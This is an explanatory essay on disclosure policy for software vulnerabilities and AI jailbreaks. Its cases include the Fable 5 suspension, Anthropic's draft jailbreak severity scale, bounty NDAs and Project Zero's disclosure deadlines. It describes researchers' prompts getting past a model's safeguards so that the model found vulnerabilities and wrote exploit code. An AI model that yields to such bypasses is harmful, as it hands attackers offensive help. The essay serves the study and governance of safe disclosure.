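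A disagreement about severity led Anthropic to take two models off the market in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model that has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon without specific details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

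The cause was a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters block as a precaution.

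Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, went further. According to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, she read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shown her privately, and said that the supposed jailbreak was the request "Fix this code". Most of the public evidence that the finding was minor therefore comes from Anthropic or someone it gave access to, which is a reason for some caution. However, Anthropic's comparison with other models is specific enough to test, so it would have been foolish to invent it.

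Anthropic does not say whether Amazon's researchers told it about the method before the government learned of it. Coordinated disclosure would have given Anthropic a chance to run those comparisons before officials chose a remedy. The government might have acted anyway, but it would have known that withdrawing Fable 5 left the same capability available in other models.

Anthropic responded with a mitigation, in the sense used earlier. It trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, to stop the reported behaviour. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, confirmed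 the decision and described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical importance, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

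Staff give a jailbreak four scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, and breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. The total gives a provisional level, which staff may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0.

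Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The Amazon finding would presumably get a zero as well, if Anthropic's tests were right. That is convenient for Anthropic, which drafted the scale just after losing its newest models because of that finding. The principle is still good, because blocking one model achieves little when a dozen others will do the same job. But somebody has to run the comparison honestly, and under the draft that will usually be the company whose model failed.

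A jailbreak can score zero on discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets full marks once it is public, so publishing it makes it more severe by definition. This accurately measures the danger, but a provider could also use the low score to give low priority to a finder who stays quiet. Finders should ask what the score would be if someone else published the same method tomorrow.

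Anthropic also lists reasons for raising a score. One is that no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". An architectural flaw could therefore receive a higher score than its outputs alone would justify. The draft doesn't specify how a higher score should affect the publication date.

At about the same time, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for reporting Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks and promised to monitor its key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and finders may send the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

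Barton-Cooper and Gleave say chemical and biological jailbreaks are treated differently because the government put pressure on Anthropic only over cyber, and the timing supports them. Another possible explanation is that software companies can repair vulnerabilities that a jailbroken model reveals, whereas nobody can recall a recipe for a pathogen. That would justify keeping prompts and outputs secret for longer, but not the lack of an open channel, since a provider can receive a report in confidence without revealing anything to the public.

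Anthropic has also committed to notifying the US government about significant jailbreaks and sharing the safeguards it builds in response. Anyone who reports a serious jailbreak to the company can expect officials to hear about it.

### Permission to publish

In its 2023 policy, OpenAI asked finders to keep vulnerabilities confidential until its security team authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. OpenAI revised its general disclosure policy on 20 November 2025, and the current page no longer has that wording. OpenAI now refers finders to its bounty programme for detailed rules, which still contained the 90-day aim in November 2025. OpenAI therefore probably still has this target for bounty reports, but it never guaranteed it, and the programme doesn't accept jailbreaks.

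OpenAI's CVE policy, issued on the same day as the revision, sets no number of days. OpenAI asks finders not to publicize details while it works on a fix, and offers to agree on a timeline once "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place". That works for a bug that will soon be patched, but if OpenAI could neither fix a flaw nor reduce its effects enough, the discussion about dates would never begin. Even a successful repair may leave little public record, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to problems on its own servers, where its hosted models run.

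Anthropic's bounty policy is friendlier in tone but no more definite. The company supports a finder's right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But under the policy, finders may not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from Anthropic, and there is no deadline for that confirmation. A finder who publishes without it probably loses the safe harbour.

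NDAs are much stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only through programmes that finders must apply to join. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, which opened to applications in August 2025, offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that answered ten questions on biological and chemical safety. Its NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and messages. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes applications throughout the year. Its rules, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, ban disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent.

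They argue that this leaves a finder with a bad choice between permanent silence and posting the jailbreak on social media. Moussouris has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay. Nobody knows how many researchers stay away for this reason. Barton-Cooper and Gleave rely mainly on critical comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, including one from someone with a close interest in the subject who wrote that an NDA was a lot to ask.

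The companies have a reasonable case for keeping dangerous prompts and answers secret. An NDA also lets a company give testers early access to safeguards it hasn't released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. In an earlier programme, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

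None of this is a reason to stop a finder from saying, a year after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long the company took to block it. That information would considerably interest customers and regulators while being of little use to an attacker. The narrower secrecy that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers, seems better. Anthropic's cyber channel suggests that a developer can manage without an NDA in at least one dangerous field.

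### When several providers have the same flaw

Telling every affected provider is hard, even for a finder willing to email them all. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues received little response when they reported that hidden characters in a text could disrupt several companies' commercial language-processing systems, and most of the providers did not implement fixes at the time.

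NDAs make it even harder to warn several providers about a shared flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether someone who submits a transferable jailbreak to one company's bounty programme may then warn the others. Under its ordinary bounty policy, Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, but its jailbreak bounty has no such clear permission. Before signing anything, a finder with a transferable flaw should therefore get written permission to warn other providers.

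A coordinator can take over much of this work, as CERT/CC did for the Inception jailbreak, and try to get every company to accept the same publication date. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 would do this for AI. Companies that build products on other companies' models are currently a weak point. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers mentioned AI vulnerabilities or products in their disclosure policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. They recommend that companies building on a model either pass reports on to its provider or tell the people who report flaws which model the product uses.

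FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities, is a first attempt to build part of this system. It sends AI flaw reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, so a finder no longer needs each company's address or a contact on its safety team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the project is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to take part. CERT/CC can deliver a report to a company that excludes jailbreaks, but it can't make the company repair the model.

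Providers can also warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks and ways to counter them. This is quicker than waiting for a finder to contact every provider, and members can exchange technical details they wouldn't give an outsider. But the finder doesn't control what the first company passes on, and developers outside the Forum may hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish figures on how much they use the arrangement.

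They would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks on a common scale, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and help finders publish when a limited embargo ends. Participating developers would fund the rewards, so the clearinghouse would have to take care to stay independent of them, particularly when it gave a sponsor's model a bad grade.

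One slow provider can also prolong a shared embargo, however well it is organised. Suppose five providers receive the same report, and four block the attack within a month while the fifth does not reply. Publishing would expose the fifth provider's users, but waiting would leave users of all five uninformed until that provider acts, unless the coordinator has set a date in advance.

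## Where the 90-day deadline comes from and how it has worked

A publication date set in advance stops one slow company from holding up everyone else. CERT/CC has used one since 2000, when it began publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It can make exceptions and publish sooner or later, for example if a fix requires more time because an established standard must change. Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to find serious vulnerabilities in widely used products, including Google's own, made 90 days the better-known deadline.

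Members of Project Zero had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) wrote in its public FAQ that many fixes then took over six months and some never arrived. The team also had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same vulnerabilities, so a slow vendor might be leaving its users exposed to people who already knew about the flaw. It therefore began telling each vendor, in the first report, that it would publish after 90 days.

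The team chose 90 days without using a formula. It wanted a deadline that was "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable". Ninety days was about half the time that the slower vendors had been taking and twice what CERT/CC allowed.

### How the rule changed

At first, Project Zero published the details on day 90 or when the vendor fixed the vulnerability, whichever came first. In February 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days, because some vendors released patches monthly and had a patch due just after the deadline. A vendor gets the extra days only if it commits to releasing the patch in that time. For vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days.

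Under the original rule, if a company released a patch on day 20, the details could appear the same day, before most users had installed it. Tim Willis of Project Zero announced that in 2020 the team would wait the full 90 days even if the vendor finished early. A vendor could then give users more time to install a patch by releasing it sooner. Willis also hoped the change would lead to more careful repairs. He wrote that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", which let attackers revive an exploit with a small change.

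The incentive didn't work very well. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long vendors took to produce patches, and vendors still worried about publication before most users had the patch. Project Zero replaced the rule with "90+30", which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users another 30 to install it. Willis called this a slight regression and said the team meant to shorten both periods. He suggested 84 and 28 days for 2022, partly because deadlines divisible by seven seldom fall on a weekend. Project Zero never made that reduction, and 90+30 lasted until November 2026.

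A report that Project Zero sent to Apple on 30 October 2026, about a vulnerability in macOS, shows how the dates worked. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists 28 January 2027 as the end of the 90 days. Applying the day counts in Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives these results:

| What Apple does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a patch on 16 December (day 47) | 15 January (day 77) |
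| Releases a patch on 21 January (day 83) | 20 February (day 113) |
| Obtains the grace period and releases a patch by 11 February (day 104) | 27 February (day 120) |
| Releases nothing and has no grace period | 28 January (day 90) |

Two weeks after that report, Project Zero adopted a new rule that puts publication on day 90 in all four situations.

The *Reporting Transparency* page dates from July 2025, when the team began announcing each report about a week after filing it. The page names the vendor, product and deadline but gives no technical details. Willis explained that many of the team's reports now concerned components such as chips and their drivers, whose makers might finish a patch long before phone companies passed it on to customers. Those companies can see the public notice and ask their supplier about the flaw. The team generally refuses to share reports privately with third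 parties such as these companies, because in its experience wider embargoes leak more often and slow down patches.

Anthropic gives more discreet notice of the vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software. It publishes a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that readers can later check the published details against the hash. Anthropic can therefore prove what it knew and when, without naming the affected project during the embargo, but a company can't use the hash to find out whether its supplier has a problem.

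### How often vendors met the deadline

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had tracked 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch. It counts the other 95.5% as fixed under the deadline, including those fixed during the grace period. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities for which a grace period was possible, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 (12.4%) in the extra 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3.1%) without a patch.

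Earlier figures are similar. In January 2020, Willis wrote that vendors had fixed 97.7% of reported bugs under the deadline, but did not give the number of reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google: Vendors Accelerate Bug Fixes to Just 52 Days* covers 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them (93.4%) and declined to fix 14. Eleven remained open, eight of them past their deadline. Repairs took an average of 52 days, down from 80 three years earlier.

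When a vendor declines to fix a reported problem, Project Zero stops treating it as a vulnerability that needs secrecy and publishes the technical details and its assessment of the vendor's reasons. The team believes this has made vendors take more care before rejecting a report.

Project Zero reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled how often it issued security updates. Many companies were improving their update systems anyway, so a comparison over time can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline. But the team had already dealt with vendors for years without a deadline and got much worse results, which is decent evidence that the deadline helped.

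Other finders can't count on the same treatment. Google acknowledged that vendors may give Project Zero's reports special attention because the team is trusted and really will publish. Microsoft, Apple and Google itself received 64% of the team's reports from 2019 to 2021. All three have large security staffs and regular ways to deliver updates.

The figures also come mostly from errors in code. Project Zero mainly examines operating systems, browsers and similar software, and it describes hardware cases as rare. Similarly, about two thirds of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's public list on 2 November 2026 concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. A programmer who finds the faulty lines can often correct them quickly, and then needs time mainly to test and release the patch. A high success rate with such errors is weak evidence of how often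 anyone can redesign a system in 90 days.

Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed vulnerabilities is also less convincing for design flaws. The team argues that an attacker usually needs to do a lot more work to turn one of its reports into a practical attack, and that people who can do that work could attack without the report. It makes an exception for problems that need only a little more work, such as design flaws and logic errors, and attackers prefer to wait for these to be disclosed.

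### Ten extensions in 2,103 cases

According to Project Zero's FAQ, Google extended the deadline in ten of 2,103 cases. Spectre and Meltdown, which together have several CVE numbers, count as one of the ten.

| Vulnerability | Normal deadline | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| macOS "task_t" flaw (CVE-2016-7613) | 90 days | 145 |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 90 days | 216 |
| Windows vulnerability under attack (CVE-2020-1027) | 7 days | 23 |
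| Three vulnerabilities under attack, found in October 2020 (CVE-2020-27930, -27932 and -27950) | 7 days | 101, 98 and 98 |
| Four vulnerabilities in Exynos phone modems (CVE-2023-24033, -26496, -26497 and -26498) | 90 days | 174, 136, 136 and 136 |

Most of these extensions had little to do with flawed designs. Four involved the much shorter deadline for vulnerabilities already under attack. Project Zero withheld details of the Samsung modem flaws because they were unusually dangerous. An attacker needed only the victim's phone number to take over the modem remotely. Only task_t, Spectre and Meltdown were design problems, and they turned out very differently.

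The task_t flaw was the easier one, because Apple owned all the code involved. Apple's kernel, the core of its operating systems, keeps a record of each running process, and many parts of the kernel use pointers to that record to refer to the process. When a process started a program with greater privileges, it kept the same record. An attacker who already had access to the record could use it to control the more privileged program.

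Because so much of the kernel relied on these records, fixing one function left others exposed. Apple released two rounds of mitigations and then, in its October 2016 updates, reworked how the kernel starts a program. Ian Beer, the Project Zero researcher who found the flaw, published the details right after. The redesign took Apple less than five months, though users still had to install it.

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in how modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker can work out secret data by measuring how long later reads take. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre lets an attacker trick another program into leaking its own data.

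Nobody could replace every vulnerable chip. Stopping processors from running instructions early was hardly practical either, because running them early is a large part of what makes processors fast. Chip makers had to write new microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Developers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to change their own products, in secret and at roughly the same time.

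Project Zero sent its first report to the chip makers on 1 June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed that a large change to the kernel was moving unusually fast even though it reduced performance. The Register reported a serious flaw in processor design on 2 January. Google and the chip makers published the next day, 216 days after Project Zero's first report and six days before the agreed date.

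Operating systems blocked Meltdown by hiding nearly all of the kernel's memory from ordinary programs, which made some computers slower. Later processors removed the flaw in hardware. Spectre has no comparable repair, and seven months of preparation produced only partial protection against it. For one variant, developers have to find and protect vulnerable places in their programs one by one. Later in January 2018, Intel told customers to stop installing some of its new microcode for Spectre because it was causing computers to restart unexpectedly. Researchers kept discovering related attacks for years afterwards.

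### Shorter deadlines from 2027

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced a rule called "Full X", under which it publishes a vulnerability's details X days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, X is 90 for now, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. Full X also removes the grace period and the 30 days users had to install a patch. In 2028, if a vendor releases a patch on day 29, Project Zero will publish the details of the attack one day later.

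Project Zero's reasons all concern large language models. Attackers can use the models to find vulnerabilities faster, and several people are more likely to find the same one during an embargo. Attackers can also work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details secret for another month protects few people. Finally, the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

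Three exceptions remain. Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting fall under Google's separate seven-day policy, Project Zero may publish early if someone else has already released the details, and a vendor can ask it to publish a vulnerability in the vendor's own product. The team says it will still grant rare extensions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, but it wants hardware companies to plan for publication, including by preparing protections other than a patch.

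Anthropic announced its own reductions three days later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* reports that from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish critical and high-severity vulnerabilities after 30 days and all others after 45, instead of 90 days for everything. It will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, down from 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Reports sent before January keep their old deadlines.

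Anthropic's deadlines are more negotiable than Project Zero's. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer (someone responsible for the software, often a volunteer) request 14 more days if a fix is making progress. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the deadline is seven days, with a possible seven more. Anthropic may also adjust a deadline if a repair is exceptionally complex. When the same weakness affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support needed to respond before publication.

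Help Net Security reports that Anthropic expects to agree on separate timelines for critical infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, and flaws that require a change to a specification, such as one that defines an internet protocol. The new rules don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for checking open-source code.

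Project Zero gives every vulnerability the same deadline, while Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* quotes Project Zero's reason, which is that severity affects only the impact on users and not the chance that attackers will find the vulnerability. Anthropic's shorter deadlines give maintainers a reason to repair serious vulnerabilities first, but they require a reliable severity rating at the start, and Anthropic's models have sometimes rated severity wrongly.

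Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) examined 27 flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding vulnerabilities. All 27 had CVE numbers by May 2026. The model's severity rating differed from the later one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a tool for running long computing jobs, as critical, but the maintainers rated it 2.3 out of 10. Under the new policy, a mistake like that could give a maintainer 15 fewer days. Anthropic's promise to generally accept the maintainer's rating should correct most of these errors, if the maintainer has time to dispute them.

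### Can vendors keep up?

Before announcing the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. They mainly worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed vulnerabilities to attackers while they were still learning to work faster. They also said a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's findings before more dangerous ones reported by others, and that some vendors might stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased in the reduction over about 14 months. This helps with the first worry, but vendors may still put Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones that have no firm deadline.

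Critics also worry about the people who fix the vulnerabilities. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck said that even if the number of new vulnerabilities levelled off, there would still be more than security teams could handle.

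Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer-run projects had fixed every vulnerability her team reported to them in 2026 in under 30 days, except one that took 31. This is strong evidence that such projects can meet the new deadline for Project Zero's reports. It doesn't fully answer Hutchins's point, since people can meet a deadline for months and still be exhausted by it. It also doesn't show how long the projects kept other reports waiting.

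Anthropic's dashboard is less encouraging. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. On 22 May, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97, or about 6%.

These percentages can't be compared with Project Zero's, partly because many of the reports were recent. In early September, Anthropic's public ledger listed only 2,096 findings as reported, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. If the ledger was complete then, well over half of the November total was less than 90 days old. But Anthropic had been adding older findings to the ledger in batches, so the true share is uncertain.

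Some of the reports may be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 directly to maintainers without first having an outside security firm check them. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. The number of known patches depends on the source. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, about a third of the dashboard's figure.

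In May, Shivam's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* reported that high-severity vulnerabilities took about two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only completed repairs, and most of Anthropic's reports had no known patch at the time, so it is weak evidence that a 30-day deadline gives enough time.

Anthropic has had trouble keeping to the old deadline. When it announced the change, it still had unpublished critical and high-severity reports that were more than 90 days old. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days before publication, which was kinder than publishing everything at once but gave them some reason to doubt the next deadline.

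Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by sending a proposed patch where it can and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. *Policy Pulse* reported that in June 2026 about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a programme that gives critical open-source projects a joint security response team.

OpenAI said in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it would leave disclosure deadlines open-ended by default, because it expected its models to find more vulnerabilities, and more complex ones, which might need longer collaboration to fix properly. More than a year later, Anthropic and Project Zero cited the growing power of the same technology as a reason to allow less time. By then, there was more evidence about how quickly attackers would benefit.

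OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer before publication. But OpenAI can publish without consent if attackers are using the vulnerability, if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted diligently, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest or OpenAI itself. These exceptions are broad enough that a maintainer can't be sure of keeping anything secret. They also don't give the maintainer a date to work towards, as the 90-day deadline was originally meant to do.

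### Reports sent to the labs

All of these rules apply when an AI company or Project Zero reports a vulnerability to someone else, so they don't set a deadline when an outside researcher reports a flaw in Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic says its outbound policy generally doesn't cover reports the company receives, which fall under a separate policy. From January, a maintainer who receives a serious report from Anthropic will normally have 30 days, but a researcher who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak will have no comparable deadline to hold the company to.

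Google has begun to publish more of the vulnerability reports it receives, but the timing depends on when it fixes the flaw. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000 from its main bounty programme. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, so reports of flaws that Google never fixes won't qualify.

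The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets legal deadlines for warning the authorities rather than the public. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

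Whether these duties cover a hosted model depends on how people reach it. The Act applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU, and to remote processing that the product needs to function and the manufacturer is responsible for. A company's chatbot app does very little without the model on the company's servers, so that model probably counts as part of the product. A model that people use only through a website probably falls outside the Act, because the Act doesn't generally treat stand-alone online services as products. The Act's coverage is less clear when one company's app relies on another company's model.

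Even if the Act covers a model, a private report of a new jailbreak won't trigger the 24-hour deadline. That deadline starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, and it's uncertain whether that describes a paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to repair vulnerabilities "without delay", but the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

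## How long a window should be

A longer response window gives the provider more time to write and test a repair. It also gives other people more time to find the same vulnerability and misuse it against users who have had no warning. If the finder publishes after 10 days, attackers may learn a method that nobody has blocked yet. But the provider has little reason to hurry if the finder promises to wait a year, and the repair may not come until near the end of that year.

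### How a deadline affects the vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this choice as a game between a social planner and a vendor. The planner is a body such as CERT/CC that acts in the public interest and decides how long to keep a vulnerability secret. The vendor decides when to release a patch. In simplified form, the model uses five quantities:

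- T is the protected period, the number of days before the planner publishes.
- τ is the day on which the vendor releases the patch.
- C(τ) is what the patch costs the vendor. Rushing is expensive, so the cost falls as τ rises.
- L(τ, T) is what users lose to attacks. The loss grows as the patch gets later, and grows fastest while the vulnerability is public and unpatched.
- λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears itself, for instance when customers leave. It lies between 0 and 1.

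The vendor chooses τ to minimise C(τ) + λL(τ, T). The planner wants to minimise C(τ) + L(τ, T), which counts all users' losses, but it controls only T. Since λ is normally below 1, the vendor gives too little weight to its users' losses and typically releases the patch later than is best for society. The planner therefore shortens T, which increases users' losses from a late patch. The vendor bears part of those losses, so it releases the patch sooner, in some cases on the day the protected period ends.

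Arora, Telang and Xu also let the vendor choose the quality of the patch, and found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better one. In another version of the model, some users can use a workaround once they know about the vulnerability. The planner then has more leverage and sets a shorter period. Total losses can still rise, because earlier publication also exposes the users who can't use the workaround.

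A real finder doesn't know the vendor's costs or the value of λ, so the model can't produce a number of days. It does help explain when a deadline will work. A vendor will hurry anyway if λ is close to 1, and will ignore the deadline if λ is close to 0, since it hardly suffers when users do. An AI provider probably bears a fair amount of the loss when a prompt injection leaks its own customers' messages, but probably much less when a jailbreak helps someone harm a stranger, unless publication also damages its reputation.

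*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al.) tested whether publication speeds up patches, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. It estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a constant 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would take 100 days on average. If publication raised the chance to 2.5%, the average remaining wait would be 40 days.

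Open-source vendors released patches faster than closed-source ones, and vendors responded faster to severe vulnerabilities. They responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed the vulnerability, so a little-known researcher shouldn't expect as fast a response as CERT/CC gets.

The study is good evidence that publication matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. Early publication was not random, and if the vulnerabilities published early were also easier to repair, publication would look more effective than it was. The study also measured the effect of publication, while a deadline is meant to prompt repairs before publication. Its data come from software vendors in the 2000s, who could usually repair the flaws reported to them.

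### How often two people find the same vulnerability

Secrecy protects users only while attackers don't know about the vulnerability. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) estimated how often independent parties find the same vulnerability. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four pieces of software and counted how many at least two parties had reported.

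| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two groups independently found the Heartbleed vulnerability in that library within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

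Most rediscovery happened early. For Chrome, 6.9% of vulnerabilities had a second finder within a month of the first report and 9.5% within three months. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. Part of this pattern comes from how the data were collected, because people have little reason to report a vulnerability once the vendor has published a patch. A vendor that patches quickly will therefore appear to have less rediscovery, even if attackers are still finding the same vulnerabilities.

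*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart also published in 2017, gives much lower figures. It covers 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group had collected over 14 years. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year. After 14 years the figure was 40%.

Herr and colleagues counted vulnerabilities that two parties had reported to a vendor, while RAND counted vulnerabilities in a secret collection that someone else later found and made public. In her slides on the RAND study, Ablon defined the collision rate as the share "independently discovered and disclosed" in a given period. Neither study would normally count a rediscovery if the second finder kept quiet.

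The two studies also looked at different kinds of vulnerabilities. RAND's collection was meant to resemble what a sophisticated government might keep for its own operations. The owner of such a collection would prefer vulnerabilities that other people are unlikely to find, since they stay useful longer. Bug reports include more vulnerabilities that many people find with the same tools, and Herr and colleagues counted cases in which an outsider and Google's automated testing system had found the same one. RAND's sample was also small, and only 61% of its 207 vulnerabilities had accurate dates.

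The higher estimates are probably the better guide for someone about to report an ordinary software vulnerability, because they come from people doing much the same work on widely used products. These estimates still don't measure how often attackers find the same vulnerabilities.

Severity may also affect the rediscovery rate. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, gave Herr and colleagues figures from its own records. Of the vulnerabilities in the most severe of its five categories, 16.9% were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% in the second category and 25.8% in the third. This is some evidence against Project Zero's view that severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a vulnerability. But lower rediscovery rates don't necessarily mean serious vulnerabilities can wait longer, because each rediscovery may do more damage.

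### Evidence that AI raises the rate

Project Zero shortened its deadlines partly because it expects AI to lead more people to find the same flaws independently, but it did not publish a measured rate of rediscovery. According to Help Net Security, the team still sees some short-term value in secrecy.

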